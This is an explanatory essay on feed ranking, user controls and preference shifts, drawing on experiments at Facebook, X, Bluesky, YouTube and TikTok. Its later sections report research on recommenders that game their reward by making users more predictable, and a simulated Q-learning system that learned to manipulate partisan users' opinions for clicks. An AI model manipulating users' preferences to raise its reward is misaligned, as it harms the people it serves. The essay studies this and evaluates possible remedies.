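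Instead of relying on retention, platforms could ask people how they feel about the service or their lives as a whole, but the answers are difficult to use. After Facebook changed its ranking in 2018 to favour "meaningful social interactions", the share of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. Cunningham and colleagues caution that such results don't prove ranking has no effect on well-being. For example, publishers may change what they post in response to a new ranking, and comparing individual users in an experiment won't reveal this.

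### Buttons, topics and instructions

People answering a survey can respond only to the company's questions. Controls let them raise a subject themselves, and platforms have added many over the past year.

Feedback buttons are the simplest way for platforms to ask users what they want. Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022) announced "Show more" and "Show less", which Facebook has since renamed "Interested" and "Not interested". According to the company's explanation in Thurrott's *Facebook Gives Users More Control Over Their Newsfeed*, "Show more" temporarily raised the ranking score of a post and others like it, and "Show less" lowered it.

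In October 2026, Facebook added a feature called Your Algorithm. *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the feature shows people the topics Facebook has inferred from their activity. They can add or remove topics, or tell a chatbot what they want to see more of. A new topic gets extra weight for a limited period. *Facebook надає користувачам більше контролю над своїм алгоритмом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Facebook may also ask follow-up questions about what someone liked or disliked.

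Instagram introduced similar controls for short videos in December 2025 and for its main feed in June 2026. But people can't use them to ask for more posts from accounts they follow, as Bell (2026) pointed out in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*. They can't ask for fewer adverts either, according to Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*. Meta lets people say which topics they prefer, but it still decides how much of the feed goes to strangers and advertisers.

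Since February 2026, Threads, Meta's text-based network, has let users change their feed by describing what they want in a public post that begins with "Dear Algo". Each request lasts three days, according to Meta (2026), and other users can repost it to apply it to their own feeds. A private version followed in June, with a choice of one, three or seven days, as Сизов (2026) describes in *Наступний крок еволюції соціальних мереж*. TikTok has also introduced similar tools, according to Ammon News' *Social media’s next evolution* (2026).

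Short time limits suit someone following a tournament, and they prevent an old request from distorting a feed for years. They suit Marta less well, because if her video site worked like Threads, she would have to ask for Portuguese lessons 52 times a year to keep them in her feed, while her midnight clicks would keep influencing it automatically.

Few people are likely to make even one request. Most platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at most a few percent of their users used any ranking control besides following accounts. One platform increased participation as much as tenfold by making its controls easier to find. According to RTTNews, Meta sees Instagram's topic controls mainly as an option people want for peace of mind, even if they seldom use it.

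Meta's setting for hiding like counts shows how much the default matters. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to switch the setting on. When the company hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. Low use of a control therefore doesn't show that people are happy without it, because many will accept either setting if changing it takes effort.

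The few people who use controls can improve the feed for everyone else. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. It still trained a model on light forms of negative feedback, such as clicking the X in the corner of a post, and used the model's predictions of dislike to rank posts. Compared with a control group, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3%, ratings of whether posts helped people understand political issues rose by 3.9%, and the amount of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%. These results measure the effect of learning from all users' feedback, not how much one person's feedback changes her own feed.

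Cunningham and colleagues note that some platforms limit the effect of negative feedback to guard against organised reporting. X also tries to prevent such reporting.

The workshop's participants suggested that an AI assistant might lead more people to use controls, since people's wishes are too varied for a fixed menu. They also noted that people who don't use buttons may not want to type out a request either.

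### Helping people describe a feed

Describing in a sentence what you want from a feed is harder than it looks. Someone who asks for "funny posts" may not think to mention that she dislikes sarcasm until her feed is full of it. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this the "articulation gap" and test whether an interview can close it.

In one experiment, 400 paid participants, all American adults, designed feeds for Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. Everyone first wrote a short description of a feed they would like. Half then answered a language model's questions about the feed's purpose, the topics it should cover and what made a post good or bad. The other half wrote a second description using written advice on the same points. A language model used each description to pick and rank posts from a collection of 20,000. Participants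 then rated the top twenty posts from both feeds, side by side and in random order, and said which feed they preferred.

| Second feed came from | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the feed from their first description |
|---|---|---|---|
| An interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| A description written with advice | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The interview raised the share of posts that people liked from 50% to 56% and cut the share they disliked from 28% to 22%. Written advice made no significant difference, so a second try alone doesn't explain the improvement. Often a single question helped. When one participant asked for news about "my community", the interviewer asked which region that meant. The participant said northeast Ohio, information that wasn't available when the first feed was made.

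Some people preferred their first feed because the interview had made the second too narrow. They found the second feed repetitive or said it had run out of good posts. One participant who wanted posts about Star Wars got fewer of them after the interview, probably because the extra requirements had diluted the main one.

The interviews also seem to have changed how people judged posts. People who had been interviewed rated even the posts in their first feed lower than the other group did. Popowski and colleagues suggest that thinking about what they wanted had made them more exacting. If so, an interview partly creates the preferences it records, rather than simply measuring existing ones more accurately. That needn't be a fault, since much of reflection is working out what one wants.

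The experiment compared two feeds that people had described in words. It can't show whether they would prefer either one to a feed that had learned from their behaviour, or whether they would still like the interview feed after a month. People may also describe themselves flatteringly in an interview. Marta might say that she wants only Portuguese lessons, then close the app at midnight when it shows her one on the subjunctive. A good interviewer would also ask what she wants to watch when she is tired.

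Participants found the interview slightly less frustrating than writing with advice, and no more demanding. But they received $11 for a session of about 40 minutes, which also included rating forty posts. Without payment, far fewer people would probably finish. Tools that let people adjust a feed after seeing it may require less effort at the start. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) introduces one such tool, MySky, which shows Bluesky users how their feed works and lets them change it.

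## What do experiments show about feeds ranked for engagement?

In early 2023, Twitter users could choose between a feed ranked by predicted engagement and one that showed the newest tweets from accounts they followed. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the two for 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed while hiding them from view, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, mixed together in random order.

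The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the newest ones. The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how much the ratings varied within the chronological feed.

| | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents (+0.24 for each). They made readers feel worse about the political side they opposed (−0.17) and slightly better about their own (+0.08). Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to make people happier and less angry, because companies test whether users come back. It made readers a little happier (+0.12), but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

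Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, but people in the audit said they wanted its political tweets less than those in the unranked feed. They slightly preferred the ranked feed for tweets in general, so the audit's results don't justify dropping engagement ranking altogether.

The comparison with followed accounts rules out the explanation that people see angry tweets only because they follow angry people. However, the ranked feed also influences whom people follow. Participants rated every tweet, including ones they would normally have scrolled past. They were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. Some may have misjudged what the people tweeting felt, but ratings of the same tweets by GPT-4, a language model, produced similar results.

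### Ranking by what readers say they want

For each tweet, participants answered "yes", "indifferent" or "no" when asked if they wanted to see tweets like it. Milli and colleagues used these answers to build a third feed for each person from the ten tweets with the best answers. These tweets were happier, less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked ones.

Tweets in the new feed were also less hostile, but almost all of that improvement came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and people can truthfully say they want to see more of them. The new feed also contained fewer tweets from the other side. Readers' feelings about the other side did not differ significantly between the new feed and the engagement feed.

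Ties were unavoidable with only three possible answers, and the researchers had broken them at random. When they favoured the less hostile tweet instead, the feed contained much less hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side. All of these feeds drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of them chosen for engagement, so polite tweets from political opponents may have been scarce. A platform would have far more tweets to choose from.

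### Switching the ranking off and on

The audit measured how people felt just after reading a tweet. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on longer-lasting effects, in which consenting Facebook and Instagram users saw a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. They spent substantially less time on the platforms than users who kept the ranked feed.

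On Facebook, participants with the chronological feed saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. But on both platforms, they also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. The chronological feed did not significantly change their political knowledge, their views on issues, or their affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one.

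This result could mean that ranking has little political influence, or that its effects persisted after it was removed, since the participants had already been using ranked feeds. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested this by switching people both to and from the ranked feed. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users of X to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. About three-quarters had started on the ranked feed, the default.

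Turning on the ranking changed some opinions. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 25.2% of those assigned to the ranked feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and gave more priority to issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime.

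Switching the ranking off had no significant effect on these opinions. The group that started on the ranked feed was about three times as large as the other, so a lack of participants doesn't explain the difference. Neither switch significantly changed party loyalty or affective polarization.

Gauthier and colleagues found a likely explanation in the accounts people followed. News organisations wrote 27% of the posts in the chronological feeds but only 11% in the ranked ones, which contained more posts from political activists and more conservative posts. People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially activists. Turning the ranking off would not have removed those accounts' posts. In the chronological feeds of people who had switched, the share of posts from conservative accounts was nine percentage points higher than in the feeds of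 people who had never switched.

People who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment were older, more educated and more likely to use X for news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for these differences, but not for traits they hadn't measured, such as a wish for control. The effects also seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents. The experiment covered only X, under one owner, in one summer, so it doesn't show that ranking for engagement always favours conservatives.

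### Moving hostile posts down the feed

Switching people to a chronological feed changes almost everything they see, so an experiment that does this can't show which posts cause an effect. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only one kind of content. *Science* published a later version of the study in 2025.

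The researchers' browser extension reordered X's ranked feed before it appeared on the screen. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. The extension treated a post as hostile if it had at least four of them. Before the researchers changed the feed, such posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw.

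The 1,256 participants took part in one of two experiments, each with its own control group. The treatment groups used their normal feeds for three days, then altered feeds for a week.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, out of 100 | +2.1 | −2.5 |
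| Anger while using the feed, out of 100 | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using the feed, out of 100 | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Removing hostile posts and adding them had opposite effects, which is good evidence that the posts themselves influence how people feel about their opponents. The size of the influence is less certain, since the 95% confidence interval for the first gain in warmth runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The differences in anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey.

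Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile posts had no significant effect on engagement, but this is weak evidence that hostility doesn't affect it, because the experiment couldn't rule out a sizeable effect. People who saw extra hostile posts reshared 1.07% of posts, against 0.52% in their control group, and even this doubling wasn't statistically significant.

In these data, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Ranking by engagement could therefore spread hostility just by favouring political posts, without favouring hostile ones over moderate ones.

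### Five alternatives on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested more alternatives for longer. They chose three rankings through a competition among researchers and added two of their own. A browser extension applied them to the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of people who used those sites on a computer. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 American election and included 9,386 people, of whom 2,729 kept their normal feeds.

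| Ranking | What it did | Effect on affective polarization, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults, attacks and outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes about either party | Not significant |
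| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones likely to interest both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible and politically varied sources | −0.044 |

Across all five combined, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 51st percentile. Stray and colleagues also express the same small effect as a narrowing of 1.5 degrees out of 100 in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one. That gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so the change equals about two and a half years of growth. In their post about the results, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team acknowledges that the change is small and that short surveys inside people's feeds showed no effects.

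Polarization was one of ten main outcomes, only three of which changed significantly. If none of the rankings had an effect, ten tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce 0.5 false positives on average. The result is more believable because estimated polarization was lower under all five rankings, and because Piccardi and colleagues had found something similar. But all five rankings were compared with the same control group, so an unusual control group would have affected every estimate.

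The other two significant outcomes were time spent and people's experience of the platforms. The rankings cut active use by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but raised it by 19 seconds on X. X's ordinary ranking was therefore not keeping people active for as long as it could have, and the company could have reduced polarization without reducing use. Facebook would apparently have had to accept slightly less use.

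People also reported slightly worse experiences overall (−0.038 standard deviations). The decline was largest with Add News (−0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064). Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news may upset people, and that the extension may have replaced posts they valued with posts from strangers. Add News also had the largest estimated effect on polarization, so a ranking can improve relations between the parties while making the feed less pleasant to read. Add News didn't significantly improve people's knowledge of the news.

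### Ranking by values

Stray and colleagues decided which qualities the feeds should promote, whereas Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let users decide. Users could assign weights to 19 basic human values from a list developed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including caring, achievement, novelty and independent thought. A language model identified which values each post expressed, and the user's weights determined how far each value raised or lowered the post.

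In one experiment, with 141 people, the weights came from a questionnaire about participants' values. In another, 250 people set the weights themselves and watched their X feeds change. Participants in both experiments then saw a feed ranked by their weights beside their ordinary one, without labels, and had to say which was which. They could tell the two apart, but this became harder as they combined more values. This result doesn't show that they preferred the feed ranked by their weights.

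The researchers also compared the order of posts in 188 of these feeds with X's original order. They used Kendall's tau, which counts how many pairs of posts appear in the same order in both lists:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A score of 1 means the two orders are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The site ranks Marta's four videos as celebrity clip, Portuguese lesson, football, bread-baking. If ranking them by her values would give lesson, bread-baking, clip, football, three of the six pairs keep their order and three reverse it, so tau is (3 − 3)/6 = 0. The average in the experiment was 0.06, which means about 53% of pairs kept their order, so X's ranking was almost unrelated to how the same posts would have been ordered by people's chosen values.

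Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, found an even larger divergence in a much smaller study of young Americans. In an opening survey, participants spent a minute scrolling through eight news posts and reacting as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones, but hadn't engaged with them any more.

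In interviews, Kim and colleagues asked 20 participants aged 19 to 24 to arrange a feed from 15 real Facebook posts. Each participant designed the feed for one of three invented people, such as a young conservative or an undecided 18-year-old. The researchers then ranked the same posts by the engagement they had received on Facebook. The participants' feeds overlapped with this ranking less than randomly generated feeds did, so participants were more likely than chance to leave out high-engagement posts or place them low.

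Several features of the study make such a result more likely. The collection deliberately included conspiracy theories and fiercely partisan posts, which people designing an ideal feed would tend to reject. The engagement ranking wasn't personalised, so it was cruder than a real platform's. Kim and colleagues also interviewed only people whose survey answers already showed a gap, meaning they had engaged with low-quality news after giving it at most one coin. We can't tell from the study how common such gaps are.

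The participants' feeds were about as politically mixed as the engagement feed, whereas the stated-preference feeds in the Twitter audit showed people less from the other side. This may be because people in the audit said what they themselves wanted to read, while these participants were choosing for someone else. Many thought that person ought to see a range of views.

### What shoppers gain from personalisation

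The strongest experimental evidence in favour of personalisation comes from shopping. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* reports a field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, in which a large online retailer introduced personalised rankings while a random comparison group saw products sorted by overall sales. People with personalised rankings searched more and bought more.

Higher sales don't prove that customers are better off, because the retailer might be pushing its most profitable products. Donnelly and colleagues therefore estimated consumer surplus, the difference between the most a person would pay for something and what she pays. If Marta would pay up to $60 for a pair of headphones and buys them for $45, her surplus is $15. A good ranking can increase her surplus by showing her a pair she values more at the same price.

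Donnelly and colleagues built a model of how people search and used it to work out what the retailer's ranking was optimized for. The ranking gave some weight to profit, but shoppers were still substantially better off than with the bestseller list. The researchers suggest that retailers may have good commercial reasons to serve their customers, who might otherwise shop elsewhere.

The estimate still treats people's choices as the measure of what is good for them, an assumption that fails in the two-selves model. It also uses a bestseller list for comparison, which ignores individual tastes. A personalised ranking that gave no weight to profit might have helped shoppers even more.

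Some of the social media results also suggest that personalisation has value. Readers in the Twitter audit slightly preferred the engagement-ranked tweets overall, and people in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reported worse experiences when researchers altered their feeds. Meta's survey-based ranking, also personalised, raised engagement and viewers' ratings.

### Why the results differ

Four of the experiments measured affective polarization directly, and only the two that targeted particular kinds of posts changed it.

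| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length of the change | Effect on affective polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological order on Facebook and Instagram | Three months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking switched on or off on X | Seven weeks | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts on X | One week | Other party 2.1 degrees warmer |
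| Stray and colleagues | Five rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X | Up to six months | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

Switching to a chronological feed changes several things at once. On Facebook, it reduced incivility, which might lower polarization, but it also increased political and untrustworthy content, which might raise polarization. These effects could cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues removed hostile posts without making the other changes.

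An experiment's findings also depend on which outcomes it measures. People's anger can change within minutes and their opinion of a current investigation within weeks, while their loyalty to a party may take years to change. Gauthier and colleagues would have found no political effect if they had asked only about partisanship and polarization. Similarly, a personalised ranking can look good to a researcher who measures purchases and bad to one who measures hostility.

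The one-week experiment changed attitudes and the three-month one didn't, so more time doesn't always produce a larger effect. What people had seen beforehand may matter more, since those who start with a ranked feed keep following the accounts it led them to. Gauthier and colleagues point out that an earlier experiment in which people left Facebook did reduce polarization. Leaving also stops people from seeing posts from those accounts.

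A result from one platform may not apply to another. The five alternative rankings increased time on X but reduced it on Facebook. Companies can also change their rankings during an experiment. Around the 2020 election, Facebook made temporary changes that reduced untrustworthy news in its ordinary feed, which Guess and colleagues used for comparison.

Each of these experiments involved only a small share of a platform's users, so politicians and publishers had no reason to change what they posted. A ranking applied to everyone could give them a reason to, as Facebook's new weights seem to have done for the Polish party. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarization more than their experiment did, partly for this reason and partly because their extension couldn't alter feeds on phones. They also cite evidence that less polarized people then share less polarizing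 posts.

That expectation is reasonable, but no one has tested it. Writers might also learn to make hostile posts sound compassionate enough to pass the classifier, much as brands on X learned to ask for copied links. A platform could find out by changing the ranking for everyone in some countries, leaving it unchanged in others, and comparing both what people post and what they read.

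## Can a recommender change the preferences it measures?

Suppose celebrity clips take up twice as much of Marta's feed in December as they did in January. Her tastes may have stayed the same while the site stopped offering her much else. The site may have strengthened her existing liking for celebrity clips. Or she may have developed a new interest in a television family she had never heard of in January and now follows every night.

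When a viewer watches more of one kind of video, the site may have narrowed what it shows her, reinforced an existing taste or created a new one. The last two are preference shifts, because the recommendations changed what she wants. Narrowing affects only what she watches, and that effect would end once the site showed her other things. People often confuse the three because they look alike in a viewing log. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to give similar people different feeds for months and then offer everyone the same choice of videos.

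### A loop in three rounds

Suppose the site shows Marta only clips and Portuguese lessons. She clicks 30% of the clips and 20% of the lessons, and the site divides her feed in proportion to those rates, so clips get 60% of it. If her tastes never changed, the split would stay at 60 to 40.

Now suppose that exposure affects taste. For every percentage point of the feed above 50% that clips take up, her click rate on clips rises by a quarter of a percentage point before the next round, and her click rate on lessons falls by the same amount.

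| Round | Clips' share of the feed | Click rate on clips | Click rate on lessons | Clicks per 100 videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 20% | 26 |
| 2 | 65% | 32.5% | 17.5% | 27 |
| 3 | 72.5% | 36.3% | 13.8% | 30 |

In a fourth round, clips would fill 84% of the feed. Total clicks rise each round, so the company would see only signs that the product is improving.

A similar spiral can happen, and the system's estimate of a person's tastes can drift, even if those tastes stay the same. Suppose the site starts with equal shares, then repeatedly divides the feed in proportion to the clicks each kind of video gets, without correcting for how often it showed each kind. Over three updates, clips go from 50% of the feed to 60%, 69% and 77%, while Marta still clicks 30% of the clips and 20% of the lessons she is shown. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020)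 simulated a loop in which recommendations became increasingly concentrated on popular items, most steeply with the BPR method. The tastes recorded in users' profiles also drifted from their starting point.

Repetition can also put people off. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) cites evidence that people quickly get bored with very similar recommendations. If exposure lowered Marta's click rate by as much as it raises it in the table, the clips' share would go from 60% to 55% to 52.5%, and the loop would correct itself. Whether a feed keeps narrowing depends on how people react to seeing more of the same, which has to be measured rather than derived from theory.

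### Facebook's amplification study

*When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021) describes Facebook's own research on feedback loops between recommendations and preferences. The model scores items by matrix factorisation and then picks some at random, with a parameter, β, that sets how much a higher score raises an item's chance of being picked. Its main assumption is that users' preferences drift slightly towards recommended items that suit them and away from those that don't.

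The researchers show that even with mild drift, preferences never stop changing unless something outside the loop intervenes. In their simulations, the chance that a user would like an item moved towards 1 for items with positive scores and towards 0 for items with negative scores. A higher β strengthened the effect because the system then showed people mostly what they already liked. But this conclusion depends on the assumed drift, and users who got bored would behave differently.

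The team also ran a test on a large video recommender in which they ranked videos with borderline nudity lower for people who had consistently seen many of them. These people saw fewer such videos, and overall engagement rose by 2%.

This result suggests that the recommender had been showing these viewers more borderline videos than was good even for engagement, so the earlier feed wasn't simply giving them what they wanted. But it doesn't show that their tastes had changed. Engagement would also have risen if the system had overestimated a taste that hadn't changed and then corrected the mistake.

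### Rewards that arrive later

A system judged on predicting clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by making people easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, regard the second as a kind of cheating, because it changes the task instead of solving it. If Marta is equally likely to want any of four topics, the best possible guess is right 25% of the time. If she wants clips nine nights out of ten, guessing clips is right 90% of the time.

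Whether training exploits this depends on what it rewards. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over a whole sequence of actions. Suppose Marta clicks football highlights 30% of the time, however many she sees. She clicks episodes of a gossip serial only 20% of the time at first, but after five of them she is hooked and clicks 60%. Over twenty showings:

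football: 20 × 0.3 = 6 clicks

gossip serial: 5 × 0.2 + 15 × 0.6 = 10 clicks

A system trained only on the next click starts with football, because 30% beats 20%, while one trained on total clicks starts with the serial. The second system can learn this from data in which early episodes lead to many later clicks, without any concept of taste. It would favour Portuguese lessons for the same reason if five of them got her hooked. Its training therefore rewards it for encouraging any taste that leads to more clicks, whether or not that taste is good for her.

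Training on the next click gives a recommender no credit for later effects, which weakens its incentive to change people's tastes. It can still change them by accident, as in the three-round loop. The incentive can also return if engineers choose between systems by their longer-run results. Krueger and colleagues studied population-based training, which trains several models at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. They built a simple prediction task in which giving a wrong answer made later answers easier to get right. Ordinary training did not produce models that used this strategy, but adding the selection step could produce models that relied on it heavily. On a simulated news site, recommenders selected this way changed users' interests earlier and faster than those trained without selection.

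A company that tests rival recommenders for weeks and keeps the one with the best retention selects in a similar way, though over far fewer rounds. Krueger and colleagues tried moving the models between separate groups of users so that no model would benefit from its own earlier influence on users. This worked in the simple tasks but not on the simulated news site.

### Putting a price on changed tastes

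Another approach is to estimate how a recommender would change people's preferences before releasing it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a model on records of what people saw and what they chose. The model estimates a person's current preferences from their history, and an assumed rule predicts their next choice from those preferences. To forecast how preferences would develop under a new recommender, the researchers let it make a recommendation to a simulated person, add the predicted choice to the history and repeat.

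They then compare these preferences with a set of "safe" ones. The comparison asks how much the recommended items would be worth to the person if their tastes had developed safely:

shift = value under the new tastes − value under the safe tastes

Marta's vector was (1.0, 0.5) and the celebrity clip's was (0.8, 0.2), which gave a score of 0.90. If months of clips changed her vector to (1.5, 0.1), the same clip would score 1.22, which is 0.32 higher than with her original tastes. But if her tastes would have moved to (1.1, 0.5) without those months of clips, the score would have risen to 0.98 anyway, and the shift measured from there is only 0.24.

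Carroll and colleagues trained the recommender with a reward that gives equal weight to engagement, to how well the chosen items would have suited people's initial tastes, and to how well they would have suited people's "natural" tastes, meaning those they would have developed with random recommendations. They tested the method on simulated users.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial tastes | Value by natural tastes |
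|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the next step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Trained for the long run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Trained for the long run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, long-run training got the most engagement by moving people towards items they would originally have found worthless. The penalty prevented most of this shift but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call that loss slight, but few companies would consider it small.

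The researchers also acknowledge that they built a simulation that rewarded manipulation, because its users chose more predictably once their tastes moved into certain regions. A real company would have to estimate its users' tastes from logs, and in the simulation such estimates were sometimes far off. When the researchers used them to train a long-run recommender without the penalty, its estimated total across the three measures was 7.17, while the true total was 3.36. The estimates still ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one.

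The hardest part is deciding which changes are safe. Using initial tastes as the standard would make every change suspect, including Marta's discovery that she loves Portuguese films, and would protect a taste she wants to lose. Carroll and colleagues' ideal standard is how a person's tastes would change if the person could see everything on offer and fully controlled their own development. They use random recommendations as a stand-in for this.

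But a random feed influences people too. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) replaced personalised feeds with average content from the whole platform. People who had been seeing a lot of toxic posts saw fewer, and people who had been seeing few saw more. If preference shifts under a random feed count as natural, so would any taste for toxic posts that the second group developed. Carroll and colleagues accept that no list of safe shifts will be complete, so their method will also penalise harmless ones.

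### The case for "user tampering"

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, argue that the danger is inherent in training a system for long-run engagement. A recommendation can change a user's opinions, which affect later clicks, and the system is rewarded for those clicks. If changing opinions brings more reward, the system can learn to do it. They say that a system exploits user tampering if it makes a recommendation that the same training would not have taught it if recommendations did not change opinions.

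They tested the idea with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each possible action. The system recommended 30 political posts in a row to one of five simulated users. Each post came from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking each of the other two kinds. Posts from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

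The trained system used roughly the first quarter of the sequence to identify which side a user was on. In the second quarter it mostly showed posts from the opposite side, which users rarely clicked, and afterwards it showed posts from their own side, which they now clicked more often. It did the same to partisan users who hadn't been part of its training, but not to the centrist user, because doing so wouldn't have gained more clicks.

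A much simpler policy, which recommended at random for the first third and then stuck with whatever had worked best, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training kept producing the tampering policy anyway. The similar rewards also suggest that, at least in this small world, a company could give up tampering without losing much reward.

The causal argument holds without the simulation, but it shows only that a system could learn to tamper with users' preferences. The only evidence that a system would do so comes from the simulation. The researchers built the polarising effect into it, based on research in which seeing opposing views made some people more partisan. A real recommender would have to find such an effect among millions of posts, while people's opinions were also changing for other reasons. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured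 how much manipulation of this kind happens in practice.

### Looking for rabbit holes

Most field research has looked for "rabbit holes", in which recommendations become more extreme as a person keeps watching. A "filter bubble", by contrast, offers more of the same. YouTube has attracted the most suspicion. *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos* (2020) found that YouTube was still likely to recommend another conspiracy video after someone clicked on one, though this had become less common over the previous year.

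A recommender's suggestions after a click don't reveal what the person would have watched without it. To find out, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues copied the viewing histories of 125 real people, including many heavy viewers of far-right videos (*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, 2023). For each person, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from that person's history. One account then watched the next 60 videos in the history. The other three followed YouTube's suggestions, one taking the top "up next" video, another a random video from the sidebar and the third a random video from the home page.

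The test accounts that followed YouTube's suggestions watched less partisan videos than the real people had chosen. The difference was small for centrists and large for the heaviest far-right viewers. In another test, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few remained on the home page after 90.

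This is strong evidence against the claim that YouTube was pushing the average viewer towards extremes in early 2023. It is less informative about preference shifts, because Hosseinmardi and colleagues treat what the real person went on to watch as the measure of that person's preferences, and years of earlier recommendations may have helped to form those preferences. They also note that YouTube had changed its system in 2019, so older accusations could have been true when people made them.

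TikTok recommends videos on some interests far more than on others. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 automated accounts, most of them for 15 days. A language model decided which videos matched each account's assigned interests. When accounts began with equal numbers of cooking videos and videos on a divisive topic, about 70% of the feed soon matched their interests, and nearly all of the matching videos were about cooking.

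Other accounts began with the divisive topic alone but watched any cooking videos that turned up. Each topic had eight such accounts. Together they saw 5,117 videos about American politics, 735 about the flat earth, 126 about vaccines and only 6 about climate change. Politics remained a large part of the feed, while cooking gradually replaced the other topics. Political accounts mostly got videos from their own side, with no drift towards either side. Four accounts that watched both sides equally got mostly left-leaning videos, and slightly more of them as time went on, which may reflect the news that month.

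Popularity does not easily explain the difference between politics and vaccines, since hashtags on both are very widely used. But the audit can only detect changes in what TikTok shows. Its accounts followed fixed instructions, so no feed could have created or reinforced a preference in them. They also liked, bookmarked and finished every matching video, which few people do. *AutoLike* (2025) cites an analysis of real TikTok data in which only 30% to 50% of the videos were personalised.

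Such findings also go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits after three years and found that the situation had changed significantly. Small differences in how the accounts behaved could change the results too.

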